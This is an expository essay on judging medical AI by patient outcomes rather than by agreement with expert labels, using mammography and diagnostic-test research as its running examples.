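# Judging AI by downstream outcomes instead of agreement with a reference label

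## What it means to call an AI's answer correct

Outcome-based evaluation of AI means judging a system by what happens after people act on its output. The more common method is to compare its output with experts' answers and count how often they match. An AI system can match the experts often without improving outcomes. Medicine has the longest experience with this gap, because researchers found it in ordinary medical tests well before AI systems read scans. The gap appears wherever an answer is only a step towards a further goal. For example, a programming assistant may write code that a reviewer approves but that never becomes part of a working product.

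Suppose an AI system flags an area of a 55-year-old woman's mammogram as suspicious, but a radiologist has looked at the same image and recorded "no cancer". We can check the AI's answer against the radiologist's, or against whether the woman develops breast cancer over the next few years. The AI may be correct by one standard and wrong by the other.

### Scoring against a label

The radiologist's "no cancer" is a *reference label*, the answer an evaluator scores the AI against. The *reference standard* is the procedure that produces the label, here one radiologist's reading. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition in question, though that method can still be wrong. Engineers often write "ground truth" instead. *Reference Standards in Artificial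 Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) notes that the 2024 edition of CLAIM, a checklist for research on AI in medical imaging, dropped that phrase because a label may itself be uncertain.

Suppose that an evaluator collects mammograms from 1,000 women, each with a reference label, and runs the AI on all of them. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

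| | Label: cancer | Label: no cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 85 | 90 | 175 |
| AI clears | 15 | 810 | 825 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 85 of 100, or 85%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. *Label agreement* is the share of all the AI's outputs, positive or negative, that match the label, here 85 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 89.5%.

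A useless system can have high overall agreement. A program that cleared every woman without looking at her image would match 900 of the 1,000 labels, slightly more than the AI does, but its sensitivity would be zero. The two kinds of error also have different consequences, since a missed cancer goes untreated while a false alarm leads to a needless biopsy. For that reason, Korevaar and colleagues prefer a separate figure for each kind of error to a single overall figure. They add that a target for sensitivity alone is usually pointless for a test that gives a number, because the person setting the threshold for a positive result can reach any sensitivity by lowering it and accepting more false alarms.

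### Where labels come from

The cheapest reference standard is a single expert's reading. Because one person can make mistakes, researchers often use two readers and call in a third when they disagree. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025) used this design to test software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. Two consultant radiologists reread 200 scans blind, and a third settled their differences. To calculate accuracy across all 5,042 scans in the collection, the evaluators assumed that the negative scans nobody had reread were free of clots.

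When no single test settles the diagnosis, a panel of experts may decide each case from the patient's history, examination, images and blood tests. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) reviewed 81 studies that used such panels. Three-quarters of the panels had three members or fewer. Researchers withheld the result of the test under evaluation from the panel in only 31% of the studies. A panel that knows the result may be swayed by it, which makes the test look better than it is. Most of the studies (83%) left out information that another team would need to repeat the procedure.

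A biopsy adds information that the image does not contain, because a pathologist examines the tissue itself. But doctors mainly biopsy patients whose findings already look suspicious, so a study that accepts only biopsy as its standard leaves out the benign findings that doctors saw no reason to biopsy. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (2024) calls this distortion spectrum bias. The common remedy in cancer research is a mixed standard, with tissue for the positive cases and follow-up for the negative ones. *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* (2026) used tissue where it existed, and otherwise at least two years of clinical and imaging follow-up with no sign of cancer.

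Judging by follow-up can mean applying any of several standards, because someone has to choose how long the follow-up lasts, and that choice can change the score a great deal. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, took Swedish screening mammograms that radiologists had already read and varied only the period within which a cancer diagnosis counted. The radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with 12 months of follow-up, 73% with 24, 54% with 36 and 33% with 48. This is probably because most cancers diagnosed within a year were ones the radiologists had spotted and sent for investigation, while a longer period includes more cancers that they had not flagged.

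The length of follow-up also affected how the radiologists compared with the AI systems. The radiologists beat all three systems in the study against the 12-month and 24-month standards, but performed about as well as them against the 36-month standard. Schurz and colleagues conclude that three years is the shortest follow-up that does not favour the radiologists. That is plausible, but similar performance at 36 months does not prove that the standard is fair, because a longer follow-up also includes tumours that nobody could have seen on the original image or that had not yet begun to grow.

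Alkhattab and Bokhary examined 44 studies of AI that detects apical periodontitis, an inflammation at the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the reference label was a person's reading of the same image the AI read, and in one more they could not establish where the label came from. One family of commercial software had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the label was two people's reading of the same X-rays, but 47.9% in another study, where two specialists made the label by reading three-dimensional CT scans blind. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to the choice of label.

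Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish three properties that people often conflate when they call a label good. A label is independent if the people who made it did not use the data that the AI read. It is accurate if it is close to the patient's true state. It has construct validity if it describes what the AI's makers claim to detect. A radiologist's reading of a mammogram is a valid label for whether a shadow is visible, but a much less valid one for whether the woman has cancer.

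The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a related distinction between comparing a diagnostic test with a reference standard and comparing it with some other method. The type of comparison determines which figures a manufacturer may report on the product. The FDA's 2007 guidance for test makers, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, has separate appendices for calculating sensitivity and specificity and for calculating agreement. *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing*, a toolkit for evaluating genetic tests, likewise reserves "sensitivity" for cases where a gold standard exists and otherwise uses "positive percent agreement".

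### From the label to the patient

Of these standards, only follow-up measures any of what the woman herself cares about. A *patient-important outcome* is one that patients care about for its own sake, such as survival, illness, symptoms, or the ability to live an ordinary life. For her, it might be whether she dies of breast cancer or how she feels during treatment.

Such outcomes can take years to appear, so researchers often use a *surrogate outcome*, an earlier or easier measure that stands in for the patient-important one. OMERACT, an international group that works on outcome measures for rheumatology, gives the example of blood pressure, which doctors use to stand in for strokes and heart attacks. Researchers expect a surrogate to predict the benefit, according to OMERACT's glossary, but it does not measure the benefit itself, so they need evidence that the prediction holds. For the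 woman with the mammogram, the size of the tumour when doctors find it would be a surrogate for her chance of dying from it.

A *process measure* records what clinicians did, such as whether they called a patient back, took a biopsy or prescribed a drug. *Beyond Accuracy* (Claeys, Prinzi and Timbrook, 2025) describes a trial called ADEQUATE, in which emergency departments tested patients for a range of respiratory viruses. Antibiotic prescribing fell by about 10% overall, though it did not change at some hospitals and rose at others. This result shows how prescribing changed, but not whether patients recovered any sooner.

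Medical test research took these measures seriously because it had begun to ask a wider question. An accuracy study asks whether a test gives the right answer. The wider question is whether patients are better off because doctors used it. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, arranged the steps between the two into a hierarchy of six levels, which applies to the mammogram case as follows:

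| Level | What researchers examine | In the mammogram case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical quality | Does the AI give consistent output on usable images? |
| 2 | Diagnostic accuracy | What are its sensitivity and specificity? |
| 3 | Effect on diagnostic thinking | Does the radiologist change her judgement after seeing the output? |
| 4 | Effect on patient management | Does the woman get a biopsy or treatment that she would not have had? |
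| 5 | Patient outcomes | Does she live longer, or in better health? |
| 6 | Costs and benefits to society | Is the gain worth what it costs? |

Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each lower level is logically necessary but not sufficient for success at higher levels. An AI that misreads most images will not help anyone through its readings, and neither will an accurate one if the radiologist ignores it or no treatment would alter the course of the disease. Process measures belong to levels 3 and 4, and patient-important outcomes to level 5.

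Most published research on medical AI has stayed at the lower levels. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, sorted the literature up to March 2023 on 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe. Two-thirds of the products had at least one peer-reviewed paper, up from 36 of 100 products three years earlier. Of the 421 papers added in the update, 57% measured accuracy at level 2 and about 24% reached any of levels 3 to 6, much the same share as before. Antonissen and colleagues acknowledge that large breast-screening trials have appeared since March 2023. However, AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?* (2026) reports that a review of lung-scan software again found little high-level clinical evidence. For accuracy studies, Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) published a reporting standard specific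 to AI, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

### Three jobs for a new test

How accurate a test needs to be depends on what people will use it for. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues observed in *Comparative accuracy* (2006) that most accuracy studies compare a new test with the reference standard but not with the tests already in use. This matters because the reference standard is often not a realistic alternative, as *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions* (2018) points out. For example, a hospital could not follow every woman for three years instead of reading her mammogram.

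Bossuyt and colleagues defined three roles for a new test. A replacement takes over from an existing test, a triage test is used first to determine who needs the existing one, and an add-on is used alongside existing tests. Judging from the trials that Schurz and colleagues describe, AI has filled all three roles in breast screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, it replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, it sorted mammograms into those for one radiologist to read and those for two. A third study kept both radiologists and used AI to pick out further cases for them to reconsider. With an add-on, researchers also need to state how they combine the results, as *Addressing the need for economic modelling* (2026) recommends. Counting a case as positive when either reader flags it raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, while requiring both to agree does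 the opposite.

How accurate a test needs to be depends on its role. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a triage test with a specificity of only 30%. It can still be useful if its sensitivity is 99.9%, because it spares three in ten healthy people further testing and misses one in a thousand sick people. A costly test that replaces a cheap one has to be substantially more accurate.

They also show how a team can derive the bar from the consequences of error, using a French-led study of sore throats in children. The study tested simple rules for deciding, from signs and symptoms, which children had a streptococcal infection and needed antibiotics. The researchers expected 35 out of 100 children to have it and wanted a rule to find about 85% of those, which meant 30 justified prescriptions. Doctors at the time prescribed antibiotics for 60 or more in every 100 children, and the researchers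 decided to accept 40. That allowed 10 unnecessary prescriptions among the 65 children without the infection, which meant a specificity of about 85%. None of the rules passed. One rule's estimates on both measures were above the bar, but their margins of error extended below it.

This is much better than calling a test "accurate" without deciding how accurate it needs to be. But the calculation still uses estimates of the consequences, and in this case the target for sensitivity came from expert opinion. To observe the consequences, researchers have to follow the patients, ideally in a trial that randomly assigns people to different tests and compares their outcomes.

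### When the AI and the labeller disagree

In the table of 1,000 women, the AI and the label differ in 105 cases. The AI flagged 90 women whom the label cleared, and cleared 15 whom the label flagged. Sensitivity and specificity count all 105 as the AI's mistakes. If the labels came from biopsies and long follow-up, that is mostly fair. If they came from a radiologist's reading, some of the 90 may have cancers that the radiologist missed, and the AI is penalized for finding them. Comparing the AI with the radiologist can't show which women those are. A 2025 commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* makes this complaint about a study of AI that reads X-rays of dogs and cats. The study's reference label was the majority opinion of the radiologists and the AI together, so the AI helped set the label it was judged against, and no definitive test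 settled the disagreements.

An independent standard, such as a biopsy result, can be used to score both an AI and the clinicians it is compared with. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* (2026) judged a general-purpose chatbot and radiologists against biopsy in 100 cases. The chatbot flagged 58 of the 61 cancers, and the radiologists flagged 50. In the 39 cases without cancer, the chatbot raised 35 false alarms and the radiologists raised 17. On review, many of the chatbot's false alarms pointed at harmless structures or at artefacts near the edge of the image. If the radiologists' readings had been the only reference, the cancers that the chatbot caught and they missed would have counted as errors, just as its extra false alarms would.

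But every patient in that study had a biopsy because a doctor had already referred her for one. The woman of 55 has none, because her radiologist saw no reason to order it. The hierarchy of levels does not solve this problem either, because it makes accuracy (level 2) a condition of benefit (level 5). If accuracy is measured against her radiologist's reading, an AI that detects more than the radiologist can fail at level 2 on the cases where it would do the most good at level 5. An evaluator still has to decide what to do when the AI disagrees with the people who wrote the labels and may be right.

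## Why agreement with expert labels cannot show that an AI is better than the labellers

Scoring by label agreement settles every disagreement between an AI and an expert in the expert's favour. The argument against this has three premises:

1. The AI's score is the share of cases in which its answer matches the label.
2. Experts make mistakes, so some labels are wrong.
3. Where a label is wrong, an AI that answers correctly loses a mark, and an AI that repeats the mistake gains one.

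When an AI is scored by its agreement with expert labels, only an AI that reproduces every label, including the mistaken ones, can get a perfect score. An AI that corrects any of the experts' mistakes must therefore score lower than one that copies every label.

### The ceiling in numbers

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have a disease, and that the experts who write the labels have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. They flag 180 of the 200 sick people and, by mistake, 80 of the 800 healthy ones. Now suppose that an AI never makes a mistake:

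| | Label: disease | Label: no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AI flags | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Perfect AI clears | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The perfect AI has a measured sensitivity of 69% (180 of 260), a specificity of 97% (720 of 740) and a label agreement of 90% against these labels. A program that copied the experts would score 100% on all three. The perfect AI's measured sensitivity falls further as the disease gets rarer. If only 10 people in 1,000 were sick, the same experts would flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people, and the AI's measured sensitivity would be about 8% (9 of 108).

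The same table also fits a bad AI. Suppose the experts were right in all 100 cases of disagreement. Then the AI missed 80 sick people whom the experts found, raised 20 false alarms of its own, and repeated every mistake the experts made. Its true sensitivity would be 50% and its true specificity 87.5%. An evaluator who has only the labels can't tell this AI from the perfect one.

A better AI can still score higher than a worse one. Suppose a second expert is as accurate as the first but makes unrelated mistakes. The two would agree in 82% of cases (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong), so the perfect AI, at 90%, would beat the second expert by eight points. As long as an AI's mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, greater accuracy raises its score, up to 90%. An AI can score above 90% only by sharing some of the labeller's mistakes. Evaluators rarely know how many it shares,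 and an AI trained on labels from the same experts could easily have learned to repeat their mistakes.

### Two apparent counterexamples

An AI can beat doctors at label agreement when the label comes from a better source than the doctors. If three experts of the kind described above vote, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Against the majority's label, a perfect AI would score 97% and a doctor outside the panel about 88%. That gap is good evidence that the AI is better than one doctor. It can't show that the AI is better than the panel, because a perfect AI's score has only risen from 90% to 97%, and it would still be marked wrong whenever the panel made a mistake. Voting also improves accuracy less if the panel's members tend to make the same mistakes, as they may when they all read the same image.

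Having a third expert settle disagreements between two others does not remove the ceiling either. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should treat the third expert's label as one more expert opinion, since a different expert might have decided the other way.

The second apparent counterexample is that an AI trained on labels with random mistakes can become more accurate than its labellers, because the mistakes follow no pattern for it to learn. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, point to research on "weak-to-strong generalization", which studies whether a strong model trained by a weaker supervisor can exceed that supervisor, possibly by drawing on knowledge it already had. This could happen, but more labels from the same supervisor would not reveal it,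 because even a perfect AI would agree with our experts only 90% of the time. To detect the improvement, researchers need a separate set of better answers, which they lack when the AI may already be better than the best experts available.

### How often experts disagree

How much the ceiling matters depends on how often experts make mistakes. The rate at which they disagree sets a minimum for that error rate, because two conflicting answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be right.

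Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check the labels on 240 chest X-rays, half from each of two public collections widely used to train and test AI. Each radiologist accepted only 49% to 59% of the labels in each collection. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, which it often misread. For example, it could turn "no evidence of pneumonia" into a label of pneumonia. Much of the disagreement was therefore not between experts. In one collection, the original report supported the checking radiologists in 64 of the 70 disputed cases.

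Comparing the two radiologists with each other gives a better measure of expert disagreement. On about 20% of the images, one accepted a label that the other rejected. One of them must have been wrong each time, so their average error rate across all the images was at least 10%, and higher if they shared any mistakes. However, Rafferty and Rajan chose equal numbers of images for each label, so the figure may not hold in routine practice.

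Elangovan and colleagues show how disagreement among labellers distorts comparisons between AI and doctors. When the label is the majority opinion, another expert with the same training should match it about as often as the labellers did. If three in five labellers typically back the majority answer, another doctor should match about 60% of the labels and has almost no chance of matching at least 80 out of 100. If nine in ten back it, the chance of matching at least 80 is 99%.

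Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists, comparing general-purpose AI models with three other radiologists. One task was to say whether the image showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. Where all five labellers agreed, the other radiologists matched the label 98% of the time, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 both matched it 72% of the time. Where the labellers split three to two, the other radiologists scored 67% and the two models scored 60% and 62%. The gap shrank from 26 points to between 5 and 7, though only 50 images had split labels.

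Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement among the labellers, and trusting the comparisons most where agreement is high. This is a good way to expose a weak AI that looks as good as doctors on average, but it is much less useful for recognising an AI that is better than doctors. Such an AI can only equal doctors on cases where they all agree and are right, so it would outperform them on cases where they disagree or all make the same mistake.

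Experts may also disagree because they want different things from an answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They used eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute joint practice session. The paper measures consistency with a coefficient that is 1 when all the variation in ratings comes from real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The coefficient also falls when the replies are similar in quality, so it may exaggerate the disagreement. On average, a rating was only about half a point from the mean of the three psychiatrists' ratings.

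But on some scales the differences were large and consistent. One scale measured how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had given a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a good reply had to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Averaging a 2 and a 4 would give these replies a 3, a rating that neither psychiatrist thought was right.

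Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different clinical philosophies, and that better measurement could not resolve this. That seems right for part of the disagreement, but another part is factual. The third psychiatrist gave weight to empathy because a cold reply might make someone close the chat and never try again. Researchers could find out whether people do that by following them over time.

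### Repairs that keep human judgement

One proposed repair is to accept that experts disagree and ask whether the AI falls within their range. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, had seven physicians read 360 conversations between a doctor and a simulated patient. Each physician listed three possible diagnoses for each conversation, and so did several language models. In its simplest form, their score is:

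relative agreement = average agreement between the AI and each expert ÷ average agreement between pairs of experts

A score above 1 means that the AI agrees with the experts more than they agree with one another. DeepSeek-V3, a language model developed in China, scored 1.16 when a match on any of the three diagnoses counted. This method is fairer than scoring against one physician because the result doesn't depend on which physician the evaluator picked.

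However, a score above 1 shows only that the AI's answers are typical of the group, which doesn't make them correct. In our earlier example, a perfect AI would agree with each expert 90% of the time and the experts would agree with each other 82% of the time, for a relative agreement of 1.10. A program that always gave the majority view of seven such experts would get almost exactly the same score. If all the experts shared a mistake, a program that made it too would score higher than an AI that corrected it. So when Kopanichuk and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3 "reliably outperforms experts" in relative recall, they have shown only that it agrees with the experts more than the experts agree with each other. For half of the conversations, the person playing the patient knew which disease they were meant to have. That knowledge could have provided an independent check, but the relative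 scores don't use it.

Yin and colleagues propose a more ambitious fix, for questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. Yin and colleagues call such a rejection a *complementary label*. Each question has a fixed list of possible answers, with one specialist responsible for each answer. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer assigned to that specialist is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label and a "no" gives a complementary one.

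The evaluator can estimate the AI's accuracy from the rejections alone. With four possible answers, three are wrong, so an AI that answers wrongly should land on the rejected answer a third of the time. If the AI chooses the rejected answer on 20 of 300 questions, it was probably wrong on about 60, which makes its accuracy 80%. In general, for *K* possible answers:

accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

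Here *q* is the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the rejected answer, 280 of 300 in the example. The estimate is less precise than one from ordinary labels, and by Yin and colleagues' formula, an evaluator would need 3.5 times as many complementary labels to match that precision in this case.

This method raises the ceiling more than relative agreement does, because it can give an AI a high score on questions that none of the specialists could have answered alone. But it assumes that the rejections are correct. Suppose that specialists reject the right answer 10% of the time and make no other mistakes. Of 1,000 questions with four possible answers, about 250 would go to the specialist responsible for the right answer, who would reject it in 25. A perfect AI would lose marks on those 25, and its estimated accuracy would be about 90%. The method also needs at least three possible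 answers, so it can't help with the mammogram, where a radiologist who rejects "cancer" has already answered "no cancer".

### The fair umpire

Medical test researchers faced the same problem when someone claimed that a new test was better than the best existing one. In *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008) suggest that, since there is no perfect judge, researchers look at how each test's results affect patients instead of trying to estimate accuracy.

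The first is to concentrate on the *discordant cases*, where the two tests give different answers. When the tests agree, doctors would usually do the same thing whichever test they used, so those patients help little in choosing between the tests. In our example, this leaves 100 of the 1,000 people to investigate. Bossuyt and colleagues likewise note that researchers who give both tests to the same patients don't always have to verify every result.

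The second principle is to settle the disagreements with a *fair umpire*. This is a third measure that can tell diseased from healthy cases and does not favour either test. It need not be perfect. Imagine a blood test that is positive in 70% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it, which is too inaccurate for diagnosing anyone. Researchers give it to the 20 people whom only the AI flagged and the 80 whom only the experts flagged, and would expect these results:

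| | Positive among the 20 flagged only by the AI | Positive among the 80 flagged only by the experts |
|---|---|---|
| If the AI was right every time | 14 (70%) | 16 (20%) |
| If the experts were right every time | 4 (20%) | 56 (70%) |

The blood test would be wrong about many individuals, but the two patterns would still be easy to tell apart. In practice, the AI and the experts would each be right some of the time. If researchers know the umpire's error rates, they can calculate how often each was right from the share of positive results. For example, a positive rate of 45% in either group would mean that about half of its members were sick. These comparisons depend on the umpire having the same error rates in both groups, which is what makes it fair.

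Cases where the AI and the expert disagree can show which is right more often, but they can't show how accurate either one is. Naaktgeboren (2013) warns that accuracy estimates can be seriously biased when researchers use a further reference test only where the first one disagrees with the test under study, because corrections can then only help the new test. If the AI and the expert make the same mistake, nobody checks the case and it still counts as a success. A program that copied the expert would have no disagreements to check, so it would keep its score of 100%.

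### What can serve as an umpire

The third principle of Glasziou and colleagues is that the evidence to use includes consequences, such as the later course of the illness and the response to treatment, as well as exposure to a cause of the disease and the results of other tests.

The later course of an illness is a natural choice because doctors group illnesses under one name partly because they have similar outcomes. *Tarnished gold* (2012), a post on the medical journal BMJ's blog, describes most diagnoses as shorthand for similar pathologies with similar outcomes. It suggests that researchers may have to show that a new test predicts patients' outcomes before doctors make it part of a disease's definition. In the mammogram case, researchers could follow the women whom only the AI flagged. If these women developed breast cancer much more often than women whom both the AI and the radiologist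 cleared, the AI had probably detected something that the radiologist missed.

Response to treatment provides similar evidence. If people flagged only by the new test do better with treatment for the disease than similar people do without treatment, many of them probably have the disease. The comparison group is essential because many people recover anyway, and some trials create one by randomising people on whom the tests disagree. When a disease has a known cause, exposure to that cause is also useful evidence. For example, a new test for tuberculosis infection becomes more credible if it is positive more often in people who have lived with an infectious patient.

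Any of these can be unfair. Short follow-up favours the radiologist if doctors act only on her readings, as probably happened with the 12-month standard in the Swedish study. Effective treatment can create a bias against the expert. If doctors give a drug that prevents strokes to everyone an expert considers at risk, few of those people will have a stroke, and the expert will seem to have raised false alarms.

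A test used to settle disagreements between the AI and the labellers is unfair if it shares the weaknesses of one side. A second radiologist who reads the same mammogram is likely to miss the same faint tumours as the first, but a biopsy does not have this problem. A test can also be fair but too weak to be useful, like a coin toss, which favours neither side but can't tell diseased people from healthy ones.

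Researchers have done little to turn these ideas into standard practice. In August 2026, White, Langendam and colleagues published *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, a review that screened 5,396 studies for methods of establishing a new reference standard and found only 13 to include. Six of the 13 set a standard for a particular condition, and five of those six used a composite, which combines the results of several tests. A composite that includes the radiologist's reading still gives her an advantage over the AI.

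White and colleagues call for formal guidance and outline four steps. A group should define what the standard is for, establish that the current one is imperfect, compare the candidates, and decide whether adopting a new one would improve patient care. A fair umpire helps most with the comparison. The decision about patient care also requires knowing what doctors would do differently with the new answers and whether that would help.

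## How a correct answer turns into a better outcome, or fails to

Suppose a biopsy shows that the 55-year-old woman has breast cancer, so the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. The AI's answer helps her only if the radiologist takes its warning seriously, a doctor offers treatment, she accepts it, and the treatment works on a tumour that the radiologist couldn't see.

### The links in the chain

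*Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) divides the path from a test to a patient's health into five steps. The patient has the test, the test gives a result, a doctor uses the result and other evidence to make a diagnosis, the doctor chooses a treatment, and the patient receives it. The framework is based partly on *test–treatment trials*, which randomise people to different tests and compare their outcomes after any treatment that follows.

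The fullest version is in a doctoral thesis by Ferrante di Ruffano (2012), *Using randomised controlled trials to evaluate the clinical effectiveness of diagnostic tests*. She worked through 103 of these trials, looking for any whose results existing theories could not explain, and added to the theory each time she found one. She ended up with 14 features of testing and treatment that can affect a patient's health:

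| Step | What can affect the patient's health |
|---|---|
| The patient has the test | How soon it happens; whether the patient can complete it; what the procedure itself does to the patient |
| The test gives a result | Whether doctors can interpret it; how accurate it is; how quickly it arrives |
| A doctor makes a diagnosis | How much the result adds to the diagnosis; how far the doctor trusts it; how soon the doctor decides |
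| The doctor chooses a treatment | Whether the diagnosis changes the plan; how confident the doctor is in the plan |
| The patient receives the treatment | How soon it starts; how well it works; whether the patient keeps to it |

Accuracy is only one of the 14. In some trials, greater accuracy led to better health. For example, doctors looking for bladder cancer found more tumours with a fluorescent dye than with white light alone. They treated the extra tumours at once, and the cancer came back less often. It probably helped that the same doctor found and treated the tumours in one procedure, so there was little chance of anyone ignoring the result.

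A test can fail to improve a patient's outcome because it gives no usable result. In a trial of patients with sudden chest pain, some had an electrocardiogram during exercise and others had an ultrasound of the heart under stress. The exercise test was more often inconclusive, in some cases because the patient could not safely take it, and doctors sent more patients in the exercise group for a further, invasive test. An accuracy study may not show this problem if it leaves out everyone without a usable result. Ferrante di Ruffano found that even in the trials in her thesis, researchers tended to exclude patients whose tests had failed.

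Doctors may also get a correct result and not act on it. In one trial, some patients with lung cancer had a PET scan, which can show where a cancer has spread, before surgeons decided whether to operate. The scans found cancers that had spread to the middle of the chest and that surgery could not cure. Acting on the results could have changed treatment for a quarter of the patients. But patients who had the scan were no more likely to avoid open chest surgery than those who did not.

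Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues give two explanations. The surgeons wanted to confirm the scans with the staging operation they were used to, and they strongly preferred to operate on everyone with a certain stage of the disease. More evidence of accuracy might persuade a surgeon who doesn't trust the scan, but it won't persuade one who would operate whatever the scan showed. The researchers could work out what had happened because they had recorded the further tests and treatments. Without those records, the trial might have looked like evidence that PET was inaccurate.

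Even if the doctor and patient both act on a correct diagnosis, the treatment may not work. A trial of people with unexplained fainting compared three ways of tilting patients on a table to find the cause. The methods differed widely in accuracy, but the time before patients fainted again was about the same in all three groups. According to the trial's report, no treatment could reliably stop the fainting, so a better diagnosis had little chance of helping.

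Patients may also not take an effective treatment, for instance because a bad experience of testing made them doubt the diagnosis. The trials in the thesis seldom measured this, so it is hard to know how often it explains a disappointing result.

### Benefits that do not need better accuracy

A new test can help patients even if it is no more accurate than the old one, most simply by doing less harm. Surgeons used to remove the lymph nodes from the armpit to check whether early breast cancer had spread. Removing only the first node or nodes that the cancer would reach causes much less arm swelling and numbness.

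A test can also help by giving an answer sooner. In a trial of patients who had developed pneumonia while on a ventilator, a rapid test identified which antibiotics would work, on average 2.8 days sooner than the standard test did. Patients who had the rapid test spent fewer days with a fever and fewer days on the ventilator. But a faster result only helps if doctors act on it sooner. In another trial, a rapid test for viruses in patients with chest infections did not lead doctors to stop or change antibiotics sooner, because they waited for the slower bacterial results.

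The effect of speed can be hard to separate from other effects. In one trial described in the thesis, patients with unstable heart disease had an X-ray examination of their heart arteries either immediately or after drug treatment, and then only if doctors still thought they needed it. Patients in the immediate group were less likely to die, have another cardiac event or return to hospital. Ferrante di Ruffano attributes this mainly to earlier treatment, since both groups had the same kind of test. But 97% of the immediate group were examined, compared with 51% of the other group, so some of the benefit may have come from examining more people.

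Doctors' confidence can matter even when two tests give the same information. Surgeons planning operations on narrowed leg arteries were more confident with an older imaging method than with CT, because calcium in the artery walls obscured the CT images. Greater confidence might lead to better surgery, but it isn't in itself a benefit to the patient. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) cites a trial in which scans for low back pain made doctors more confident in their diagnoses without changing their treatment plans.

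Finally, a test can change what patients believe about their health. In one trial, patients with low back pain who had an X-ray reported more pain and worse health than those who only saw a doctor. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues suggest that harmless signs of wear on the X-ray may have convinced patients that something was wrong. But Staub and colleagues point to research in which such patients did slightly better after a scan, apparently because it reassured them. Since the same kind of test can have either effect, researchers need to measure how patients respond rather than assume that more information helps them.

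These examples can be reconciled with Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy, in which success at each level is necessary for success at the levels above, if the hierarchy requires adequate accuracy rather than improved accuracy. Read this way, the hierarchy is also compatible with Ferrante di Ruffano's argument that superior accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for better health. A fast test that was usually wrong would not help anyone, but one that was as accurate as a slower test might. An AI that agreed with the radiologist about every mammogram could still help women if it gave them their results the same day instead of two weeks later.

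### Adding up the benefits and harms

When a new test's only advantage is accuracy, it can help only the people whose results it changes. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues give an example in which 20% of the people in a trial have a disease and the new test raises sensitivity by 20 percentage points. The extra cases it detects make up only 4% of everyone in the trial, which is one reason such trials often have to be very large.

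For a test that finds more cases but also raises more false alarms, we can estimate the overall effect with a simple formula:

events averted = uptake × (extra true positives × treatment benefit − extra false positives × harm)

An "event" is something bad that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a stroke or a death. The treatment benefit is how much treatment lowers a sick person's risk of an event, after subtracting any events that the treatment causes. The harm is the chance that a false alarm leads to an equally serious event, for example through needless surgery. Uptake is the share of people with a changed result whose care changes because of it.

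Suppose that 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 5% of them have. A new test raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% but lowers specificity by two percentage points. Treatment cuts a sick person's risk of an event by five points, and each false alarm carries a 1% risk of causing one. If everyone acts on the results, we get:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cases found | 10% of 500 sick people | 50 |
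| Events averted by treating them | 5% of 50 | 2.5 |
| Extra false alarms | 2% of 9,500 healthy people | 190 |
| Events caused by false alarms | 1% of 190 | 1.9 |
| Net events averted | 2.5 − 1.9 | 0.6 |

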